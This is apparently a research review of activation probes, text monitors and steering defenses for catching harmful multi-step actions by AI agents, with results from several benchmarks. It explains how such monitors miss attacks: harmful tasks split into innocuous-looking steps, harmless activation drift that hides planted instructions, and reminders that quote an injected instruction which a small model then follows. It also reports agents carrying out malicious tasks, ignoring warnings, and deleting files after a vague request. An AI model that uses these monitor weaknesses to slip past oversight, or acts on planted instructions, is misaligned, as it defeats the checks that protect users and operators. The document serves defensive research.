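More context didn't solve the problem of false alarms. Pramod and colleagues tested three Gemma monitors on both decomposition attacks and prompt injections. In five of these six tests, no threshold caught any attacks while flagging at most 2% of harmless runs, because too many harmless runs received the highest possible score. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on a smaller sample. When it read the whole history, it caught 55% of the decomposition attacks and flagged none of roughly 130 harmless runs, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of about 2%.

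Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Asking the monitors to reason step by step made them produce at least 38 times as much text, but it raised the AUROC only slightly on Gemma and lowered it slightly on Qwen3.6.

When a guard model misses harm in the text, the agent's activations may still carry a signal of it. The guard's verdict depends on its own training, categories and threshold, while the activations come from a different and often larger network that has processed the tool results as well as the requests. The ToolShield results give some reason to expect a signal there. With a few thousand tokens of lessons in its context, Claude refused most of the tasks it had previously completed, so it could recognize the harm in those conversations. But the lessons may have led Claude to work out something it otherwise wouldn't have.

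The success of other text monitors shows that the conversation contains enough evidence for a model that is checking for harm, but not that a probe on the agent's activations could detect the harm too. An agent tidying a safety log is tasked with putting dates in the right column, and may never infer that its steps are harmful in combination. If it doesn't, a probe can't read that conclusion from the activations, although the probe might still learn to combine the information they contain about the separate steps.

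## Probes retrained on labelled agent steps

Training a probe on labeled recordings of agents at work directly tests whether it can learn to combine information from separate steps. Two research teams have done this, one with a few hundred steps per model and the other with a million pieces of conversation. What the probes learned depended heavily on what each team counted as harmful.

### One probe for every step

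Luo and colleagues built a benchmark of 194 tasks for agents that operate a Linux computer through typed commands. In 98 tasks, the user asks for something malicious, such as stealing data or gaining administrator rights. In the other 96, the user asks for ordinary work, such as inspecting files or fixing an error. Agents based on three small open-weight models attempted the tasks by running real commands in isolated containers.

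The researchers trained one linear probe per model and used it at every step. The probe reads a single activation at the last token of the context, just before the agent writes its next output, so it has to predict whether the coming command will be harmful. The researchers trained the probe on about 60% of the tasks and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing particular tasks.

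| Model | Harmful test steps | Harmless test steps | Accuracy | Harmless steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 241 | 228 | 99.2% | 1 to 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78 | 158 | 97.5% | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14 | 72 | 95.3% | 3 |

The average accuracy was 97.3%. The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, so the last column gives the counts implied by its accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines misses and false positives). These false positives amount to about 1% of harmless steps for Llama, 3% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma. All these results are slightly optimistic because they come from the layers that did best on the test tasks.

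The best text-based detector for each model was 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the probe. But the language models that served as judges were prompted to flag any "potential risk", while the labels used a narrower definition, which the probe had learned from examples.

### What counts as a harmful step

A step is labelled positive (harmful) if the agent's output directly performs, writes or triggers an unsafe operation, such as installing hidden remote access. Refusals and all steps in benign tasks are labelled negative. The main test leaves out steps that only prepare an attack. Luo and colleagues reason that labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful would teach the probe to recognize the task instead of the moment to intervene. They acknowledge that the omitted steps still carry some risk.

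This choice leaves the probe a possible shortcut, because the user's first message usually states the malicious purpose and stays in the context throughout the run. A probe that only recognized malicious tasks would classify every harmful step and every benign task correctly, and would misclassify only refusals.

The Gemma results suggest that its probe could tell whether the agent was about to comply, not just whether the task was malicious. Luo and colleagues found 27 strong refusals in Gemma's test trajectories. If these are all among the 86 test steps, a probe that only recognized malicious tasks could be right about at most 69% of the steps, but Gemma's probe was right about 95.3%. The Llama results are less informative because there were only 16 strong refusals among 469 steps, so a probe could reach about 97% accuracy just by recognizing the task.

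Recognizing a malicious task or an approaching refusal wouldn't help with the falsified safety log, because the user never states a malicious purpose and the agent has no obvious reason to refuse. Under the labeling rule, copying the log, editing a column and deleting old files on request would probably all be labeled negative. Adding the run to the training data would then train the probe to give all of these steps low scores. The 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how the probe would perform on runs in which no step directly carries out an attack.

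Qwen's probe also had trouble with prompt injection. It didn't reliably flag the step after a malicious instruction appeared in a tool result.

### One step before the harm

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the same probes could anticipate an attack by checking whether they flagged the step immediately before each harmful one. The probes flagged 12 of 13 such steps for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. Over five training runs, they flagged an average of 96.9% for Llama and 89.7% for Qwen. Gemma had no such steps.

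Every step in this test came just before harm, so a probe that flagged every step would have scored 100%. These probes did not do that in the main test, where they rarely flagged steps in benign tasks. But neither test includes preparatory steps in malicious tasks that did not lead to harm, so the probes may have recognized the malicious task without anticipating the next command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 11 of Llama's 13 steps from the text alone, so the evidence was not only in the activations.

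Luo and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their agents rarely prepared an attack over several steps. The small models tended to try to do everything in one command and then fix the command, which produced a series of harmful steps with little harmless work before them.

### Steering ten numbers

To steer the agent after an alarm, the defense adds the same amount, α, at every token to the ten entries of the activation for which the probe's "harmful" and "harmless" weights differ most. A second language model tries different values of α, about eight per step, and rates the resulting commands for safety and usefulness. The defense keeps the command with the highest value of

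0.6 × safety + 0.4 × usefulness.

The test used the first harmful step from each malicious test task. GPT-4o judged an intervention successful if the agent refused or showed awareness of the danger. It also recorded how often the output collapsed into repetition or stopped mid-sentence. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, steering | Attack success, ten random entries | Collapsed output, steering |
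|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.3 | 4.4 | 26.1 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9 | 14.3 | not tested | 14.3 |

Steering ten random entries also stopped many attacks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the activations and letting a second model choose the best of several commands. Llama's attack success rate changed erratically with the number of entries steered, from 64.3% with five to 16.7% with ten and 59.5% with fifteen. The samples were also small, with 14 steps for Gemma and 23 for Qwen.

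With the whole defense running, the agents still completed 91% to 96% of the benign tasks they had completed without it. Losing one benign task in every 11 to 23 would be a serious drawback on a busy service.

### A probe with a memory

Alfano and colleagues built a much larger system, the Iris Cyber Probe, at Reflection AI. Iris detects cyber misuse by reading the activations of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, so other researchers can read the same activations.

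Iris processes every token in three stages. The first stage, the feature map, takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam, rescales them and reduces them to 64 features. A nonlinear function then lets the features represent more than a weighted sum could.

The second stage is a small recurrent network called a minGRU. It keeps a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at each token by the rule

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) × mₜ₋₁ + gₜ × nₜ.

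Here mₜ is the memory after token t, nₜ is the proposed new content, and gₜ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old memory to replace. The network computes both nₜ and gₜ from the current token's features, with a separate value for each memory entry. The last stage turns the memory into a harm score between 0 and 1, as a linear probe does with an activation.

Suppose one memory entry is 0 when the agent reads a token that reveals a destructive purpose. If the gate is 0.9 and the proposed content is 1, the entry rises to 0.9. If the gate is then 0.001 and the proposed content is 0 for the next 100 tokens, the entry falls only to about 0.81. With a gate of 0.05, it would fall to about 0.005 over the same 100 tokens. Training therefore determines which information the probe retains and for how long.

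### Labels for each chunk

The training data consist of about 52,000 conversations, including real use of deployed models, vendor material and attacks generated by an automated red-teaming system. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, and a judge model labeled each chunk by working through a series of questions about Reflection's cyber policy. When an answer was uncertain, the judge worked through more specific questions or followed both branches, and it assigned a label only if all possible outcomes agreed. Very few chunks remained unlabeled.

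The judge labeled each chunk using only the conversation up to and including that chunk, so its labels could reflect harm that depends on earlier steps. If a similar policy covered office fraud, a judge could label the requests to copy the log and add a column as harmless, then label the later request to enter 28 March as harmful because an inspection certificate earlier in the conversation was dated May. But the paper doesn't report how many harmful chunks would look harmless without their context, so we don't know how often Iris had to learn this dependence. It also doesn't test decomposition attacks separately.

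Training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk. The aim is for at least one token in a harmful chunk to score high and for every token in a harmless chunk to score low.

Alfano and colleagues compared this method with using one label for the whole trace. They measured AUROC at false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 means guessing. In three matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.89 to 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while those trained on trace labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. Trace labels did slightly better at separating harmful traces from harmless ones, with 0.95 to 0.96 against 0.94 to 0.95. A probe trained on trace labels can therefore detect harmful traces well but locate the harm within them poorly.

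### What Iris caught

The main test used 6,282 traces kept out of training. The researchers set thresholds on separate validation traces so that each monitor flagged at most 5% or at most 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares Iris with a probe that has no memory and with a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. All figures are percentages.

| Result | Iris | Probe without memory | Kimi K3 |
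|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Harmful traces caught, 5% setting | 94.1 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0 | 50.3 | 27.7 |
| Harmful traces caught, 1% setting | 80.2 | 75.7 | 64.9 |

At the 5% setting, Iris and Kimi K3 caught nearly the same share of harmful traces but differed greatly in locating the harm. Iris also flagged more harmless chunks, because the researchers had set the thresholds by trace.

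The comparison doesn't show that the activations contain more evidence than the text. Iris learned from about a million labels that came from the same process as the test labels. Kimi K3 scored each chunk in one call, using a written policy. A text monitor trained on the same labels as Iris might have done much better.

The false alarm rate varied widely with the source of the traces. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 6.9% of harmless traces from Reflection's deployment data, 9.6% and 19.3% of those from the two vendors (the latter with a wide margin of error), and 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. At the 1% setting, it flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions. An operator whose users mostly write software could therefore expect far fewer interruptions than one serving security professionals.

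Training on agent traces didn't guarantee good results on other kinds of agent traces. Alfano and colleagues trained two versions of Iris on about the same number of chunks. One used only synthetic traces from their red-teaming system, and the other used a mixture that included deployment and vendor data. On new synthetic traces, the synthetic-only version had a restricted AUROC for chunks of 0.937, and the mixed version had 0.930. On deployment and vendor traces, they scored 0.698 and 0.836 respectively. A developer therefore needs training data that resemble the service's actual traffic.

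Some differences between training and test traces mattered much less. Probes trained on traces with simulated tools worked almost as well on traces in which the tools really ran. Training on direct requests and testing on adversarial ones lowered the score only from 0.917 to 0.910. Both comparisons used traces from the red-teaming system.

The paper doesn't compare Iris with a content-trained probe on the same traces, so it's unclear how much of Iris's performance came from retraining. It does test transfer in the opposite direction, from long agent traces to isolated requests about cyberattacks. At the 5% setting, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. All three text monitors did better than Iris at low false-positive rates on this test.

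### Replayed attacks

Alfano and colleagues also tested Iris on attacks that Shade, an automated attacker, had already carried out against Beam. Shade made 15,507 attempts to produce 88 kinds of harmful behavior, and a separate judge counted 1,282 of them (8.27%) as successful.

When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, Iris flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. The remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attempts, went unflagged. That figure rises to 0.72% if only alarms before the answer are counted.

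The remaining successes covered 16 of the 88 behaviors, down from 77 without Iris. An attacker who wanted one of those 16 behaviors could still have obtained it. Shade also received no feedback from Iris, so it couldn't search for attacks that avoided the probe.

### Destruction presented as routine offboarding

In one synthetic trace from the test set, a user appears to be shutting down a billing system. The user says they are resuming an offboarding run, and asks the agent to check that it can reach the systems and to list what they are going to wipe. Neither Iris nor Kimi K3 raises an alarm at this point.

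The agent makes six tool calls and reports back. The user then asks for a "sanitization pass", which includes overwriting the billing ledger's data with random bytes so that nobody can recover it. Iris flags this request and the agent's next chunk, which contains the agent's reasoning and the command that starts the destruction. Flagging the request gives the system time to intervene before the command runs.

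Kimi K3 flagged neither chunk, but it didn't rate them as clearly safe. It scored the request 55 out of 100, against a threshold of 63, and the agent's response 50, against a threshold of 73. Lower thresholds would have caught both chunks but also caused more false alarms elsewhere. The scores came with no explanation.

The false story makes this example harder than a direct request for destruction, because a company may have good reasons to wipe an old system. But the second request openly asks the agent to make financial records unrecoverable, so a content-trained probe might have flagged it too. Unlike with the safety log, the agent can see the danger without combining several harmless-looking edits. Many of the example's details are artificial, since a language model generated the tool results.

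### Why memory helps to locate harm

The probe without memory scores each token from its current activation alone. Its restricted AUROC for chunks was 0.835, compared with 0.884 for Iris. For whole traces, the two were much closer, at 0.939 and 0.950.

A monitor needs only one alarm to catch a harmful trace, and the harmful test traces average almost nine harmful chunks each. In one example from deployment data, Iris flagged all eight harmful chunks. The probe without memory missed four of the later ones but still caught the trace. Such misses would matter much more to an operator who wanted to stop each harmful action than to one who wanted to find accounts to review.

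Memory helps a probe even though each activation already depends on everything earlier in the context. Beam computes its activations to predict the next token, so they don't necessarily represent harm clearly. In the middle of a long command, an activation may mainly represent the syntax or the next part of a file name. Information about the user's earlier request may be faint, or in a form that a small probe can't extract. A probe with memory can store that information when it is clearest and combine it with later activations.

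Alfano and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their results. With 10,000 training chunks, the probes with and without memory were about equally good at locating harm. The probes with memory did better when trained on more data, as one would expect if the network has to learn what to store.

Another probe took a weighted average over all earlier tokens and scored 0.786 for chunks, less than the probe without memory. Such an average may stay high after an alarming passage even when the agent has returned to harmless work, whereas the minGRU can learn to replace old information.

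Iris also flagged chunks labelled harmless more often when they came from harmful traces. At the 5% setting, it flagged 21.0% of these chunks, compared with 0.8% of chunks in harmless traces. The researchers inspected some of the flagged chunks from harmful traces and thought that many did contain harm that the judge had missed. Others may have been flagged because an earlier harmful request affected the probe for too long.

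The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful traces, earlier in 10%, and later in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alarm. By contrast, the text monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on decomposition attacks almost always erred early when they mistimed an alarm. The two studies used different traces and labeling rules, so this contrast may not reflect a general difference between probes and text monitors.

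### Longer histories

A memory that passes through every token could preserve a clue from the start of a long run, but it could also lose the clue or fill with irrelevant material. Alfano and colleagues grouped chunks from their synthetic traces by how many tokens preceded them. Iris, the other probes and the text monitors all became less accurate as the history grew longer, but Iris had the highest estimated score at every length.

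The cause isn't clear. Chunks late in a long run may differ in content from those near the beginning, and only 29 traces had more than 128,000 tokens of earlier history. In harmless coding sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, Iris raised fewer false alarms than the probe without memory, though the margins of error were wide.

Kramár and colleagues studied a different long-context problem in their probes for Google's Gemini. Their test prompts hid a single harmful request in a very large amount of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of these attacks, because averaging dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 50 tokens in a 500,000-token prompt makes up only 0.01% of the tokens being averaged.

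The probe they selected computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The Gemini probe takes the highest window score, so it can't add up weak evidence from steps thousands of tokens apart. It depends on the model having already combined that evidence in its activations.

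### Four designs compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads all layers of Anthropic's Claude models. It is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe is simpler than Iris but reads more layers. In the paper's tests, probes that read fewer layers were less robust to attacks.

| Probe | Activations it reads | How it combines tokens | What each label covers |
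|---|---|---|---|
| MechSuits | One layer, last token before each output | It doesn't | One step |
| Iris | One layer, every token | Learned memory | One chunk |
| Gemini probe | One layer, user's input | Ten-token windows, then the highest | Whole input |
| Anthropic probe | All layers, every token | Running average | One exchange |

Anthropic's training data label whole exchanges, which is a problem for a probe that scores each token as it arrives. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the score on those words towards 0.5, because they appear once with each label.

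Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in an exchange the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's smoothed score before its conversion to a probability, and the sum covers all positions s. The constant τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. With τ = 1, a position with a score of 4 has almost 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The harmless opening can therefore keep a low score even when the exchange as a whole is harmful. Iris uses almost the same method within each chunk.

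In Anthropic's system, a high probe score triggers a second check instead of an immediate refusal. A language model trained as a classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines its score with the probe's. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, but the system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the probe could be sensitive without causing many refusals. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that passing about 8% of cases to a language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research papers, reports that both companies have deployed such systems. Both sets of figures cover single inputs or exchanges, not whole agent runs.

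Anthropic's researchers also found that their earlier system could miss a harmful question if an attacker scattered its fragments through harmless text and told the model to join them. They replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with a classifier that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. This made such attacks easier to detect, because the model often reassembled the fragments as it began to answer.

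An agent can falsify the safety log without writing out the full plan. Exchange labels could mark the whole job as harmful, but the training method works best when some tokens stand out, and in this case none may. Chunk labels could mark the false entry once the context reveals it. If even that entry looks harmless to the judge, a detector would need a label for the whole run or a way to track how the activations drift from one step to the next.

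## Reading the drift of activations over a whole run

An agent's activations shift with every message and tool result. A detector can measure each shift and add them up over the run, so that several small moves towards harm count as much as one large one. Wang and colleagues used this idea to build a defense called DART ("detect, attribute and remind"). Their tests are the most direct evidence so far that a probe can catch multi-turn attacks on agents, but it's less clear what the probe responds to.

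### Adding up the shifts

DART divides a run into segments. Each segment is a new user message or tool result, together with anything the agent has written since the previous segment. DART reads one activation at the end of each segment, at the last token and at a fixed layer. Call the activation after the agent's standing instructions h₀, the one after the first segment h₁, and so on. The transition for segment i, counting from zero, is

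δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ.

To find a safety direction u, the researchers subtract the average transition in harmless runs from the average in harmful ones. A segment's score rᵢ measures how far its transition goes in that direction, and Aₜ is the running total:

rᵢ = δᵢ · u and Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ.

DART raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold using a separate set of harmless runs, so that about 10% of them exceed it at some point.

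Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and the four segments of an attack score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. No single segment comes close to the threshold, but the running total rises from 0.4 to 0.9, 1.5 and then 2.2, which triggers the alarm at the fourth segment.

### Why the total is a probe on the latest activation

Written out in full, the sum contains every intermediate activation twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, which leaves

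Aₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u.

If every run begins with the same standing instructions, h₀ · u is a constant, and DART's alarm is an ordinary linear probe on the latest activation. Two runs that reach the same activation then get the same total, regardless of the steps between. The evidence accumulates in the model's context, and the first three segments in the example count towards the alarm only because the activation after the fourth still reflects them.

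The total can therefore also lose evidence. If the total is 1.5 and the agent reads a long, harmless file that moves its activation back by 1.2, the total drops to 0.3. The learned memory in Iris could in principle keep the earlier signal, but DART has nowhere to store it.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, had already used the same sum to detect users who try to extract private information from an agent over several turns. They note that it measures total displacement and doesn't retain the path. They also fitted a second probe directly on the displacement from the start of the conversation, and it performed similarly to the first, which was fitted on single transitions. The first probe raised one false alarm, and the second missed two attacks of a kind absent from its training data. Das and Fioretto call this comparison preliminary, but similar results are expected from the algebra,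 since the probes differ only in how their directions were fitted.

Even that difference can be small. The transitions within a run sum to its total displacement, so if the fitting data include every transition, the average transition depends only on where the runs started, where they ended and how many segments they had.

The separate scores still help locate the segment that caused an alarm. To learn from the order of steps, a detector would have to process the sequence in some other way. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a separate observer model to estimate the risk partway through a run.

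### How harmless drift hides an attack

Activations also move during ordinary work. If each segment in the example also had a harmless drift of −0.3, the four scores would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their total would be only 1.0, and the attack would go unnoticed.

Lowering the threshold doesn't always solve this. Suppose a harmless run has six segments that each score −0.3. Its running total is highest after the first segment, at −0.3. If an attacker plants an instruction that raises the fourth segment's score by 0.7, the totals become −0.3, −0.6, −0.9, −0.5, −0.8 and −1.1. The highest is still −0.3, so no threshold on it can separate the two runs, even though the fourth segment's score of 0.4 clearly stands out.

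Wang and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. With Qwen3-8B on ASEval, harmless segments scored −12.7 on average. With Qwen3-32B, the total peaked before the attack began in every harmful test run. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) also reports steady drift over multi-turn conversations, in that case away from activations associated with refusal.

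Wang and colleagues remove the harmless drift from the safety direction in two stages, which they call denoising. Let w be the plain direction and d the average harmless transition, scaled to length 1. The first stage computes

u = w − (w · d) d,

so that the average harmless transition scores exactly zero. Suppose harmful transitions average (1, 1) and harmless ones (−1, 0). Then w is (2, 1), and an average harmless segment scores −2. Subtracting the part of w that lies along d leaves u = (0, 1). Harmless segments now average 0 and harmful ones 1. The gap between them is smaller, but a long harmless run no longer builds up a large negative total.

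Individual harmless runs can still drift far from the average, so the second stage also removes the directions in which harmless transitions vary most. On ASEval with Qwen3-8B, the plain direction had an AUROC of 0.712 for whole runs. Removing the harmless average alone raised this only to 0.750 and produced false alarms in 20% of harmless runs. Removing one more direction gave an AUROC of 0.912 with no false alarms, and removing 16 directions in total gave 0.958.

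The removed directions mostly reflect the structure of tool use. The average harmless transition largely tracks how far into the run a segment comes, and the main variations separate tool results from user messages and one tool from another. Denoising improved results by removing the harmless movement that had been accumulating in the total. It did not make the probe better at recognizing individual planted segments. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for single segments barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.685.

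### The ASEval runs

To build ASEval, Ma and colleagues had three language models write harmless multi-turn work sessions, each with its own files and scripted user messages. They kept 742 that passed their checks. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three models, then planted adversarial content in these sessions to make 1,512 harmful cases.

The adversarial content is in one user message in 48.5% of the harmful cases, in one tool result in 30.7%, and spread over several turns in only 20.8%. Some cases contain no explicitly malicious instruction. For example, an agent may interpret a vague request to tidy a folder as permission to delete files.

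Ma and colleagues ran each case three times on agents based on 11 models. A judge model read the complete record and decided whether the agent had carried out the harm. It disagreed with a human annotator on 7 of 200 records. Agents carried out the harm at least once in 51.3% of the cases spread over several turns, 40.9% of those with one altered user message, and 13.6% of those with one altered tool result. Spreading an attack over several turns evidently helps the attacker, but most of ASEval tests whether a defense can find an adversarial passage in one place.

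### Detection results

DART is a trace-trained defense that needs little data. For each model and benchmark, Wang and colleagues fitted the direction on 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs. They set the threshold on 40 other runs and tested on 40 harmful and 40 harmless ones, all from the same benchmark. The six models have 8 to 32 billion parameters.

DART caught every attack on MT-AgentRisk with or without denoising, so the table gives false-positive rates for that benchmark. It gives detection results for ASEval, where about a quarter of the segments in a harmful run contain the attack. All rates are per trajectory.

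| Model | ASEval AUROC, plain | ASEval AUROC, denoised | ASEval attacks caught, plain | ASEval attacks caught, denoised | MT-AgentRisk false positives, plain | MT-AgentRisk false positives, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 | 0.958 | 33% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 | 0.897 | 25% | 75% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 | 0.979 | 7% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.573 | 0.946 | 12% | 85% | 35% | 17% |
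| Mistral-24B | 0.710 | 0.943 | 40% | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.651 | 0.942 | 10% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

Denoising raised the share of attacks caught on ASEval from 7–40% to 60–85%. On MT-AgentRisk, it lowered the average false-positive rate from 20% to 12%.

On the imaginary service with 100,000 harmless runs a day, a 12% rate would mean 12,000 false alarms a day. On ASEval, the denoised monitor flagged none of the harmless runs for any model, but with only 40 such runs per model, the true rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). The result is also surprising, because a threshold that 10% of harmless runs exceed should have produced about four false alarms per model. The runs used to set the threshold may have scored higher than the test runs, and an operator couldn't count on that happening again.

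The monitor added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per segment because the researchers ran the model a second time to obtain the activations. If the monitor took them from the agent's own computation, it would add a fraction of a millisecond.

### Locating the harmful segment

An alarm in a harmful run isn't necessarily a response to the harm. Using the plain direction on Qwen3-32B, DART flagged four harmful ASEval runs, all before the attack had begun. Denoising greatly improved the timing. On the two models with published timing results, 84% to 87% of flagged runs crossed the threshold at or after the first planted segment. If early alarms don't count, the share of attacks caught on these two models falls from 78% to about 66%.

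When DART raises an alarm, it attributes the shift to the segment with the highest score so far. On five of the six models, the highest-scoring segment in a harmful run was planted 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% for a segment chosen at random. This would save a reviewer a lot of reading.

Attribution is harder to define for a divided task. If a user spreads the falsification of the safety log over five requests, each request contributes, and the highest-scoring one may be no more harmful than the others. Removing that request might not stop the attack, since Wang and colleagues note that the remaining turns of a divided task still carry the attack.

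### Missed attacks and ignored reminders

After an alarm, DART adds a reminder to the agent's context. The reminder quotes the highest-scoring segment, warns that the conversation is building towards an unsafe outcome and tells the agent to decline. The agent then decides what to do next. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Result | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 100% | 75% |
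| Attack success without DART | 84% | 97% |
| Attack success with DART | 25% | 52% |
| Harmless runs without a refusal, before DART | 93% | 97% |
| Harmless runs without a refusal, with DART | 85% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's final response isn't a refusal. DART flagged every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so in each attack that still succeeded there, the agent received a reminder and didn't refuse. This happened in about half of the runs with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and in none with Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-24B.

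Missed attacks and ineffective reminders both matter on ASEval. DART missed 25% of the attacks, so misses can account for at most 25 percentage points of the remaining 52% attack success rate. The other 27 or more must come from agents that didn't refuse after a reminder. A perfect detector with the same reminder would therefore still have left many attacks counted as successful.

Counting refusals is also a poor way to score ASEval. If an agent ignores a planted instruction and finishes the user's legitimate work, its final response isn't a refusal, so a correct response counts as a successful attack. An agent that does the harm and refuses only at the end counts as safe. Ma and colleagues used a judge that looks at the agent's actions, and they found much lower rates. On average across their 11 models, agents carried out the harm in at least one of three attempts in 22.9% of cases with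 standard attacks and 47.4% with attacks designed for agents. Most of those models are much larger than those Wang and colleagues tested, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a starting rate of 97% probably overstates how often agents did harm.

On MT-AgentRisk, the attack success rate was 25% with DART and 55% with ToolShield, the defense that gives agents safety lessons in advance. But DART's false alarms led some agents to refuse ordinary work, so agents responded without a refusal in 85% of harmless runs with DART, compared with 91% with ToolShield. For Mistral-24B, the model with the most false alarms, the rate fell from 97.5% to 75%.

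The reminder can even make an attack more likely to succeed. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, because the small model followed the malicious instruction quoted in the reminder. In the same tests, replacing the flagged material with a placeholder kept attack success at or below 9% on every model tested.

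### Alarms at the first message

Denoising and accumulation don't explain the near-perfect separation on MT-AgentRisk, because even the plain direction had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model. A comparison by Wang and colleagues also suggests that most alarms came very early. On four models, they tested a reminder that quotes the highest-scoring segment against one that quotes the two highest. The two versions quoted different material in only 2 of 160 harmful runs.

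If an alarm came after several segments, the second version would normally have an extra segment to quote. Nearly all the alarms therefore seem to have come after the first user message, when there was only one segment. The researchers say this happened in many runs. The total at that point is a single score, so accumulation over steps can't have contributed.

If a harmful task is divided well into steps, the first message shouldn't reveal the harm. In the safety-log example, the first message only asks the agent to copy the log and tidy the dates. If a monitor flags that message but doesn't flag honest bookkeeping, it must be responding to something other than the falsification.

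Some first messages in MT-AgentRisk may be openly suspicious. In most tasks, Li and colleagues disguise the harmful action instead of dividing it, and the disguise can begin with harmful content in the first turn. Differences in wording could also help the probe, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote all the harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues paired each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, but conversations about the same database can still differ in subject and style. Running a word-counting classifier on the same first messages, much as Schwarz did with single requests, would show how much of the result these differences explain.

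ASEval should be less vulnerable to this problem because its harmful runs are altered versions of harmless ones, but the early alarms described above raise a similar doubt. A harmful run should match its harmless source until the first planted segment. Yet on each of the two models with timing results, four or five of the 40 harmful runs crossed the threshold before that point, and none of the 40 harmless runs ever did. If each harmful run's source is also in the test set, those early-crossing runs must differ from their sources before the labeled point, perhaps because the planting process changed an earlier message or file.

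### Detecting an instruction or detecting harm

A probe trained on planted instructions might learn to recognize any instruction that appears where it doesn't belong. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with a probe direction fitted on prompt injections. They planted material in otherwise identical contexts and counted how often the probe flagged it.

| Planted material | Average score | Flagged |
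|---|---|---|
| None | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless text without an instruction | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction, worded like an attack | 8.6 | 98% |
| Malicious instruction | 21.5 | 100% |

At the threshold used, the probe detected planted instructions but barely distinguished harmless from malicious ones. The malicious instructions did score higher, so the activations contain some information about harm. When the researchers trained on some goals and tested on others while keeping the surrounding wording fixed, the AUROC for malicious against harmless goals averaged 0.97. It was 0.89 when the harmless goals also had effects outside the agent, such as sending a message.

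Agents often read legitimate instructions, such as an email from a colleague asking for a file by Friday. The harmless instructions in the test imitated the format of an attack, so an ordinary email might score much lower. But the harmless ASEval runs contain no planted instructions, so their lack of false alarms doesn't show whether the probe would flag such an email. In the safety-log example, all the instructions come from the user, so a probe for out-of-place instructions would have nothing to detect.

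### Tests on other tasks and other kinds of harm

Fitting a direction on MT-AgentRisk and testing it on ASEval, or the reverse, would give the clearest evidence that DART detects something general about multi-turn attacks, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test. They do test transfer on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, whose four areas are office work, banking, team chat and travel. They fitted the direction on three areas and tested it on the fourth. The average AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across models, so the signal from a planted instruction doesn't depend much on the subject of the work.

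In this test, using transitions instead of the activations themselves raised the average across models from 0.884 to 0.925. That advantage applies to scoring single segments, but the scores again add up to the latest activation minus a constant.

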